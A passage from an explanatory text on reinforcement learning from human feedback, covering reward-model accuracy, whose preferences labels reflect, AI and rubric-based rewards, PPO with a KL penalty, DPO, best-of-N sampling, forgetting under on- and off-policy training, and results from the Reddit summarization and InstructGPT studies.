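
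No predictor could get close to 100% accuracy on such data, because labelers often disagree. If a share $m$ of labelers is on the majority side of a pair, two randomly chosen labelers agree on it with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and a perfect predictor, which always picks the majority's favorite, is right with probability $m$. If $m$ were the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 72.6% would put $m$ at 0.84, so a perfect predictor would be right 84% of the time. If labelers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be right only 72.6% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the highest possible accuracy was therefore between about 73% and 84%, and the reward models' 69.6% was not far below it.

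Recent measurements fall in a similar range. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested their own reward models and earlier open ones on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human choices between answers. *DualEval* (2026) reports how often each of two reward models picked the winning answer in a chatbot arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Random guessing would score 50% on each row of the table.

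| Choices to predict | Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| held-out InstructGPT labelers (Ouyang and colleagues) | OpenAI, 6B | 69.6% |
| PPE Preference (Liu and colleagues) | eight earlier open models | 59.2–64.2% |
| PPE Preference (Liu and colleagues) | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 77.3% |
| 376 general arena pairs (*DualEval*) | public model | 59.6% |
| 376 general arena pairs (*DualEval*) | proprietary model | 74.2% |

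The rows come from different people and requests, so they don't show whether reward models have improved since InstructGPT. Skywork's developers also reported its figure themselves. Still, a current reward model evidently gets about a quarter of human choices wrong, and many public ones get more than a third wrong. Accuracy also varies by subject. On mathematics, the proprietary model in *DualEval* was right 87.5% of the time, probably because people agree more readily about a correct solution than about a good essay.

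Other benchmarks avoid relying on human taste by testing whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must usually pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, again from Skywork, scored 84.1% overall. It did worst on requests with a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter "u", where it scored 66.3%. In one part of the benchmark, the request is to name a color of the rainbow, and "red" and "green" should get similar scores, both well above any wrong answer. Malik and colleagues warn against simply picking the top-scoring model, because in their training experiments results could suffer badly when the reward model and the assistant came from different model families.

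### Whose preferences the score reflects

Human feedback comes from a particular group of people. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

The preferences of the researchers and OpenAI's customers counted along with those of the labelers. The researchers chose labelers partly for agreeing with them, wrote the labelers' instructions, and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this *extension*, since the labelers extend the designers' judgment to more cases. Customers had influence because they supplied most of the requests, and many of them had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees.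 But the customers did not judge the answers, so a labeler had to guess what the writer of each request wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the result held beyond the labelers they had chosen. A second group, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. This suggests that the result didn't depend on the particular individuals chosen, but it is weaker evidence that other populations would agree, because both groups came from the same two suppliers.

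A more basic doubt is whether every label records a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual procedure assumes the labeler has a preference and the task captures it, and these assumptions hold only sometimes. A person paid to choose will pick an answer even when they don't care about either one, and the loss treats that choice the same as a firmly held preference. Labelers also tend to favor agreement, length and familiar wording, and a reward model learns these tendencies too.

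People with firm preferences often disagree. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of answers. On 45.6% of the pairs, at least one person preferred the first answer overall and at least one preferred the second. People disagreed much less about harmlessness, with fully consistent judgments on 87.1% of the examples. In a second dataset, HelpSteer2, about a quarter of the answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain why disagreement depended so much on the quality being judged. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, different interpretations and different values among the causes.

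A single score hides differences among labelers. Suppose someone asks whether to quit their job, and labelers compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. If they choose the blunt answer 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. This value is the same whether everyone leans slightly towards bluntness or 60% always want bluntness and 40% always want gentleness. In the second case, a good assistant would try to find out which kind of person it was answering. But the scores don't distinguish the two cases, and training for a higher score favors the blunt answer for everyone.

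Bradley-Terry training also doesn't account for how much people care. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, when labelers differ in ways the model can't observe, this training acts like a *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others, regardless of how strongly each voter feels. If the blunt answer slightly pleases 60% of people and badly hurts 40%, it still wins. Ouyang and colleagues suggested giving more weight to a minority group's judgments when a text particularly affects that group. That would have been hard with their own data, because most of the comparisons were judged by only one labeler.

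Wang and colleagues propose a reward model that produces a spread of possible scores instead of a single number. Its scores formed several clusters for 63.2% of the HelpSteer2 answers on which people's helpfulness ratings were polarized. But this also happened for 37.6% of the answers on which people largely agreed, so the clusters are a weak guide to disagreement. Standard RLHF still needs a single number, so Wang and colleagues average the scores. Predicting what a particular person would like also remains difficult. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this, the best model scored below 76% in every subject area.

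### Scores from AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and developers now get much of their preference data from language models. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, *constitutional AI*, in 2022. People write a list of principles, such as that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. A language model then picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and its choices replace a human labeler's as training data for a reward model. In the original work, the AI judged only harmlessness, and people still judged helpfulness.

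Open recipes have since built comparisons without asking people to judge the answers. For OLMo 2, Ai2 had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions, then built comparisons from the ratings. When Ai2 updated this procedure for *Olmo 3*, using better models to write the answers brought no improvement at first. The data improved once the researchers made sure that the chosen answer was clearly better than the rejected one. They also added pairs that simply treat a strong model's answer as better than a weak model's, and combining the two kinds of pairs worked better than using either alone. Human preferences still influence the ratings indirectly, because OpenAI trains its GPT models on human feedback.

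A *rubric* makes the standard more explicit by breaking the quality of an answer into separate criteria. An AI judge checks each one, and a program combines the results into a score. With weights $w_i$ and results $g_i$ between 0 and 1, a simple version is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

A rubric for a question about a sleeping pill might give 3 points for the correct maximum dose, 2 for a warning about alcohol and 1 for plain language. An answer that has everything except the warning scores $4/6 = 0.67$. The rubric's writer decides how much the dose counts, whereas in a Bradley-Terry score that depends on how many labelers happen to notice it. One drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that rubric scores depend heavily on the quality of the judge. Someone also has to write a good rubric for each kind of request.

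*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained with human comparisons to write a new rubric for each research question. People first compare pairs of reports on the same question, and the model earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report they preferred above the other. The reward also depends on the rubric's format and an AI judge's assessment of it, so only the ranking part is based directly on human judgments of the reports.

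Some requests don't need a judge. A *verifiable reward* is a score from a mechanical check, in the simplest case 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. The check might compare the final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or run a program against unit tests. OLMo 2's last training stage used such rewards on two sets of mathematics problems, though researchers disagree about whether this kind of training creates new abilities. A mechanical check isn't affected by fatigue or flattery, but it covers only what it tests, so a wrong argument that arrives at the right number still scores 1. Developers must also decide whether to reward other qualities, such as style or brevity, and by how much.

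According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), preference-based reward models apply very broadly but need human or AI judgments and can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need answers that a program can check. Large developers therefore combine several sources of reward. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that simple rules and test cases can score tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the company no longer uses reward models that output only a number. Instead, the model being trained also judges answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains it to judge well. The report says this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek considers the resulting scores highly robust, but a model that judges its own answers may miss mistakes that come from its own misconceptions.

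The Skywork experiments suggest that a modest number of careful human judgments can still improve a reward model a great deal. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million public comparisons, many of them labeled by language models. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million pairs without quality control did not improve the reward model. In a smaller experiment, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Language models then checked the remaining millions of pairs, using the human labels as a guide.

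How the annotators worked made a large difference. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, the researchers added data from the same annotators under three conditions. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer required. It rose by 3.2 points when they followed a full protocol, in which they checked the answers before choosing between them, using a search engine for facts and AI assistants that could run code. The smallest gain could be chance, since the three batches of data already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, but the largest is hard to explain by chance.

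## Training the model to score higher

A reward model can predict which answer people would prefer, but it doesn't write answers. In the last step of RLHF, the developer uses its scores to train the assistant, usually starting from a model already trained on example answers. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after request $x$.

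### Sample, score, adjust

Training repeats a loop. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the program changes the policy's weights to make that answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. The updated policy then writes the next answers.

As an invented example, suppose a barely tuned model has only four possible replies to "What is the capital of France?"

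| Reply | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more quiz questions | 0.60 | −1 | −0.65 | −0.39 |
| "Lyon" | 0.10 | −1 | −0.65 | −0.07 |
| "Paris" | 0.25 | 1 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| a full, friendly sentence with "Paris" | 0.05 | 2 | 2.35 | 0.12 |

The model's average reward is −0.35. An answer's *advantage* $A$ is its reward minus this average. If each reply $i$ has its own score $z_i$, which the model converts into a probability $\pi_i$, then sampling reply $y$ changes each score in proportion to

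$$A(y)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[i = y] - \pi_i\big).$$

The bracketed term is the same as in instruction tuning, where a labeler supplied the answer and the multiplier was always 1. Now the model generates the answer, and the multiplier can be negative, which makes a bad answer less likely.

The last column shows $\pi_i A_i$, the push on reply $i$ averaged over many samples. "Paris" gets almost three times the push of the friendly sentence, despite its lower reward, because the model writes it five times as often. Later in training, once the average reward rises above 1, "Paris" has a negative advantage, and sampling it makes it less likely.

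### Proximal policy optimization

InstructGPT was trained with an algorithm called *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had tested it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so a developer would like to update the model several times on each batch of answers. But after the first update, the model is different from the one that wrote them. Schulman and colleagues found that repeated updates on the same batch often changed the policy (the model being trained) far too much.

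In a language model, PPO therefore tracks how much each token's probability has changed since the program sampled the batch. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.25 and the limit is 20%, the training objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.30. If the same token were in a bad answer, the objective would stop rewarding decreases below 0.20. The limit doesn't apply to changes in the wrong direction, so later updates can still correct them.

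On seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO with a 20% limit scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Without any limit or penalty, the score was −0.39, mainly because the policy trained on one task ended up scoring far below the random policy it started from.

Ouyang and colleagues sampled 256,000 answers to about 31,000 customer requests, roughly eight per request. They processed the answers in 500 rounds of 512, split each round into eight groups of 64, and used each answer for only one update, which made 4,000 updates in total. A separate *value model* with 6 billion parameters predicted the expected reward, which the program used to calculate advantages. The training program therefore ran four networks: the policy, the reward model, the value model and a frozen copy of the starting model.

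### The penalty for moving away

The frozen copy is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each request, RLHF maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x, y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second, the *KL penalty*, reduces the total when the policy departs from the reference model. The *KL divergence* is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward.

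In the example, a policy that always wrote the friendly sentence would get a reward of 2. Its KL divergence would be $\log(1/0.05) = 3.00$, so with $\beta = 1$ its total would be −1.00. The reference model has a higher total of −0.35, which is its average reward with no penalty.

Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse*. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the average reward rises whenever probability moves from the second-best answer to the best. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Otherwise, the policy can find bad answers with high scores.

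The program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token of a sampled answer. This gives the right penalty on average, so the program never has to compute the sum over all answers.

Ouyang and colleagues found that this penalty was not enough to prevent losses on some public language tests. They added a term that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining text}}\,[\log \pi(x)].$$

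This term is the original next-token objective, used alongside the new one. The researchers used about 2 million pieces of pretraining text, eight times the number of sampled answers, with $\gamma = 27.8$. The KL penalty applies only to answers to customers' requests, so without this term the policy could become much worse at predicting other text, such as a French newspaper article. Labelers liked the models about equally with and without the term.

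### The ideal solution

The RLHF objective has an exact solution if the policy can choose the probabilities for each request freely. For a given request, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the results sum to 1. To see that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

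$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substitute this into the objective. The terms with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, leaving

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

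For the four replies, the solution is:

| Reply | Reward | Reference | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more quiz questions | −1 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| "Lyon" | −1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| "Paris" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| friendly sentence | 2 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

With $\beta = 1$, the weight for "Paris" is $0.25 \times e^1 = 0.68$. The four weights sum to $Z = 1.31$, so the new probability of "Paris" is $0.68/1.31 = 0.52$. The friendly sentence has a higher reward but remains less likely than "Paris", because the reference model rarely produced it. Halving $\beta$ increases the effect of the reward and makes the friendly sentence more likely than "Paris".

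The quiz questions and "Lyon" have the same reward, so the questions remain six times as likely as "Lyon" at any $\beta$. The ideal solution changes the relative probability of two answers only when their rewards differ. It therefore keeps the reference model's habits and mistakes wherever the reward model doesn't distinguish between answers.

The ideal solution also gives no probability to an answer whose reference probability is 0, however high its reward, because it only multiplies the probabilities the reference model already assigns. A real language model never outputs a probability of exactly 0, but the same is approximately true for extremely unlikely answers.

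### Rewards as evidence

Korbak and colleagues noticed that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. To apply that rule, a person starts with a *prior* probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Here the reference model supplies the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the measure of fit to the evidence, and the ideal policy is the *posterior*, the updated probabilities.

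On this reading, $\beta$ determines how strongly the evidence counts. Updating twice with $\beta = 1$ gives the same result as updating once with $\beta = 0.5$, because $e^{r} \times e^{r} = e^{2r}$. When the rewards come from a Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that labelers prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, or at odds of 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the update multiplies the odds between the two answers by that same factor.

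InstructGPT's $\beta$ was 0.02, which amounts to counting the same evidence 50 times. A reward difference of 1 then multiplies the odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. In the France example, the ideal policy would almost always give the friendly sentence. This is hard to defend as a reasonable update on what labelers said, since more than a quarter of them would have preferred plain "Paris".

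The Bayesian reading helps separate two ways in which training can fail. The target $\pi^*$ may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or the algorithm may fail to reach a good target. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They say that maximizing reward without a KL penalty makes the output degenerate, while some methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF. They admit that the Bayesian account doesn't explain, for example, why Anthropic researchers found that reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. It also offers little help in choosing settings such as the learning rate.

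### Where real training departs from the ideal

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) say in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that PPO is designed to approximate the ideal solution when it runs nearly to convergence on a flexible enough model. Real training only partly meets these conditions.

The formula treats every request separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes friendly sentences more likely after the question about France also makes them more likely after a question about Germany, and perhaps after a request for computer code. This is useful because it lets the training help with requests outside the training set, but it also prevents the network from setting each probability to its ideal value independently.

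Training also uses only a small sample of possible answers. If the friendly sentence kept its initial probability of 5%, a set of eight samples would include it only 34% of the time. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would almost certainly never appear, so the reward model could not score it.

Repeated sampling partly makes up for this. Training on other requests teaches the policy to write friendly sentences, which then become more likely here too and soon appear among the samples. Over many rounds, training can therefore produce a model that often gives an answer the reference model would hardly ever have written. Reweighting accurately describes the ideal solution, but it doesn't strictly limit what training can produce.

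Finally, developers stop training early. InstructGPT's 4,000 updates probably ended far from the nearly deterministic policy that $\beta = 0.02$ implies, so the number of updates may matter as much as $\beta$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit KL penalty made little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. At the same divergence, the penalty raised reward-model scores but not the true reward that those scores were meant to estimate.

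### Learning directly from comparisons

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that uses the formula for the ideal solution to remove both the reward model and the sampling loop.

The derivation starts from the expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are about $10^{241}$ answers of 50 tokens, so this is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both. It cancels. Putting the policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$:

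$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the score. The policy acts as its own reward model.

Suppose 73% of labelers prefer the friendly sentence to "Paris". At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the formula gives a preference of 50%. In the ideal solution for $\beta = 1$, the probability of the friendly sentence has risen from 0.05 to 0.283 and that of "Paris" from 0.25 to 0.520. The logarithms of these ratios are 1.73 and 0.73. Their difference is 1, so the formula gives 73%, which matches the labelers' preference.

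As in reward-model training, each update favors the winner over the loser and is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and it trains on a fixed set of comparisons much as instruction tuning trains on a fixed set of answers. It did at least as well as PPO in the 2023 experiments, which covered summarization, single-turn dialogue and controlling the sentiment of text. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's much larger assistants.

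The DPO loss depends only on how the winner's probability changes relative to the loser's, so it can improve even when both fall. If the friendly sentence drops from 0.05 to 0.025 and "Paris" from 0.25 to 0.025, the predicted preference for the friendly sentence with $\beta = 1$ rises from 50% to 83%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18. Yet the two correct answers have together lost most of their probability to replies outside the comparison, possibly including "Lyon". Training on comparisons between all four replies would correct this, but real data covers only a tiny fraction of possible answers, and DPO does not sample new ones to find out where the probability went.

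### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer with a reward model can also improve answers without changing any weights. In *best-of-N* selection, the reference model writes $N$ answers to the same request, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

With the four replies from before, best-of-4 gives the friendly sentence 19% of the time, "Paris" 57% of the time, and one of the bad replies 24% of the time. With best-of-16, the figures are 56%, 44% and 0.3%, close to those of the ideal RLHF solution for $\beta = 0.5$.

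Both methods reweight the reference model's answers, but they use the rewards differently. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N depends only on how an answer ranks. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If ties are rare and each individual answer is unlikely, then

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \approx N\, U(y)^{N-1}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

With $N = 16$, best-of-N makes an answer at the top of the ranking 16 times as likely and one in the middle about 2,000 times less likely. If the friendly sentence had a reward of 200 instead of 2, best-of-N would choose it just as often, but the ideal RLHF policy would produce it almost every time. Best-of-N is therefore less affected when a reward model ranks answers correctly but exaggerates the differences between them.

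Best-of-$N$ sampling can make an answer at most $N$ times as likely as it was, so with $N = 1{,}000$, a one-in-a-million reply is still rare, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance. The main drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to write $N$ answers for every question, whereas RLHF needs extra computation only during training.

### The model's own answers or a fixed set

PPO trains on answers that the policy has just written, which is called *on-policy* training. Instruction tuning and standard DPO are *off-policy*, meaning they train on a fixed set of answers. On-policy training takes more compute because the model must keep writing new answers. In 2025, two groups reported that it also preserves more of the model's existing abilities.

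In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other tasks. They trained some models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained others on fixed sets of correct answers, written either by a larger model or by the model itself before training began. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the target task with hardly any loss on the others, while training on either kind of fixed set led to much more forgetting.

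Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to fresh samples. They got similar results in most cases without the KL penalty, which would be the more obvious explanation. Training on answers from the original model wasn't enough, but having the model write a new set at the start of each epoch reduced forgetting substantially, and this takes much less compute than sampling before every update.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation that follows from the ideal solution. A task usually has many correct answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for either "Paris" or the friendly sentence and 0 for everything else. Among the policies that always answer correctly, the one closest to the reference model keeps the original 5-to-1 ratio, giving "Paris" 83% of the time and the friendly sentence 17%. Its KL divergence is $\log(1/0.30) = 1.20$. If a fixed training set contains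 only friendly sentences, a model that learns it perfectly also always answers correctly, but its divergence is 3.00, much further from the reference model than necessary. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, on-policy training with such a reward leads to the closest solution even without a KL penalty.

They then tested whether the distance explains the forgetting. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones in handwritten images, where any even digit counted as correct for an even image, and measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across both kinds of training. In language models with 3 billion parameters, it accounted for 71%. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs.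 On the digits, divergence in the penalty's direction accounted for 93%. The size of the change in the weights was a much worse predictor.

When the researchers built the fixed set of digit labels that required the least movement from the model, training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so fixed data wasn't harmful in itself. On science questions, a method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers preserved as much as full reinforcement learning, which suggests the benefit didn't come from learning what to avoid. SimPO, a relative of DPO that trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning.

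Another explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training on fixed answers averages over the data, whereas reinforcement learning averages over the policy's own answers. Chen and colleagues simulated this with bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the simulated model had a separate curve for each, the reinforcement learning version moved the new one and left the old one almost unchanged. When the model had a single curve, the reinforcement learning version forgot slightly more than the fixed-data version. The simulation therefore supports the explanation only if language models resemble the two-curve case, which Chen and colleagues think they do but the simulation can't show.

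Experiments by Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, cast doubt on whether a model's own samples are necessary. The researchers trained small student models to match the token probabilities of a larger teacher, which let them change who wrote the answers and keep everything else the same. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times higher, they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether the student or the teacher had written the answers. The student's own answers did help with harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but this advantage didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning.

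In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran some of the experiments in which training on fixed data had compared poorly. In one, a Qwen model trained to use software tools scored 1.03 points lower on the new task with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, but these settings preserved 9.27 points on a set of older abilities. The tool test has 97 questions, so the drop was equivalent to one question. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the most forgetting. With different settings, training on fixed data matched the gain from reinforcement learning and caused essentially no forgetting.

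The disagreement is partly about how to choose settings. If researchers pick the learning rate with the best score on the new task, they may accept a large loss elsewhere for a tiny gain. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower rate when training on fixed data and found that the model forgot less but also learned less, even with more epochs. Joshi and colleagues also varied the batch size, and smaller batches give the model more updates per epoch, which may be why their low rates worked. But Shenfeld and colleagues had already compared the best trade-offs from dozens of settings and still found a gap, so poor tuning may not explain every result.

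Most of this evidence fits the idea that forgetting depends on how far the model moves. A low learning rate limits the movement directly, and sampling from the model limits it by starting with answers that are already likely. Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy method was less sensitive to its settings, although it too could cause severe forgetting with the wrong ones. Researchers are now trying to get the same protection when training on fixed data. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes a way to rewrite the data so that it is closer to what the model would write itself. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) instead proposes moving the model through a series of nearby intermediate targets, which limits how far it can go at each step.

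These findings apply only indirectly to RLHF. The reinforcement learning experiments by Chen and Shenfeld and their colleagues rewarded correct answers rather than answers people liked, and used models far smaller than the largest assistants. InstructGPT was trained on its own samples with a KL penalty, but Ouyang and colleagues still had to mix in ordinary text to limit the drop in its scores on public tests.

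## How much more useful the answers become

Before OpenAI used example answers, comparisons and reinforcement learning to build a general assistant, it tested the whole sequence on the narrow task of summarizing Reddit posts. People can judge fairly easily whether a summary conveys what a post says, but no simple formula measures this well.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained GPT-3-style models to imitate the summaries that writers had added to 123,169 of their posts. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model to predict which summary people chose, and trained the summarizer to score well on it, using PPO with a KL penalty.

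Labelers compared each model's summaries with those by the posts' own writers. They preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times as large that had trained only on example summaries. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers would prefer the smaller model's summary in about 67% of direct comparisons between the two. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did even better.

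In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice before his first date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The summary from the model trained only on example summaries mentioned the date and the beach and asked what to bring and do. The RLHF model's summary also mentioned the cycling and his nerves. This fits the labelers' ratings, in which *coverage* (the share of important information that a summary includes) improved more than any other quality. Labelers gave the top overall score to 45% of the summaries by the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, compared with 20% for the model trained only on examples and 23% for those written by the posts' own writers.

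Some of the gain came from the RLHF models writing longer summaries. With length controlled for, the larger model still beat the writers' summaries about 65% of the time, down roughly 5 points. Length explained about a third of its lead over the model of the same size trained only to imitate summaries. The training also helped with news articles. Without being fine-tuned on news, the RLHF model summarized them almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned for that purpose.

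The reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time. Stiennon and colleagues did not have the resources to collect an equal amount of high-quality example summaries. The experiment therefore shows that adding comparisons works much better than only imitating ordinary Reddit users, but it doesn't show that comparisons work better than spending the same human effort on better examples.

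More optimization did not always help, either. When the researchers let the summarizer move further from its starting point to get a higher reward, labelers at first liked its summaries more and then less. Eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues then used the method to train InstructGPT on the wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. On requests from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data, labelers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which has about 135 times as many parameters.

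GPT-3 on its own is a weak baseline, since a base model often doesn't answer at all. The researchers therefore also tested it with a prompt containing solved examples. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and they used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. InstructGPT beat this prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. The prompt lowered InstructGPT's odds of winning from 5.7 to 1 to 2.4 to 1, which closed roughly half of the gap between the two models on the Bradley-Terry scale without any training.

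The researchers also compared every model with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on example answers. The models trained with RLHF did best, followed by the model trained on example answers, prompted GPT-3, and plain GPT-3.

The ranking of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps between them. InstructGPT beat the model trained on example answers 73% of the time (±2 points) and prompted GPT-3 71% of the time (±4 points). Those figures alone suggest that these two opponents are about equally good. Given the margins of error, they don't show how much training on example answers adds to a good prompt. The trained model does have the practical advantage that users don't have to write such a prompt.

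Labelers also found that InstructGPT more often kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and less often missed the task altogether. It made up fewer facts when it had a text to work from.

In one of the researchers' examples, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts. InstructGPT wrote the story, although more than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English. In another example, the prompt asks what a list in a short program is for. GPT-3 produced four options for a multiple-choice question, while InstructGPT answered the question, though its explanation wasn't quite correct.

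The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the difference, and GPT-3 did answer the question about the program about half the time. InstructGPT still struggled with requests that set several constraints at once, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

### Other judges and other prompts

The result held with the second group of labelers, who had produced no training data. But the test requests could also have favored InstructGPT, because customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT and many were plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly.

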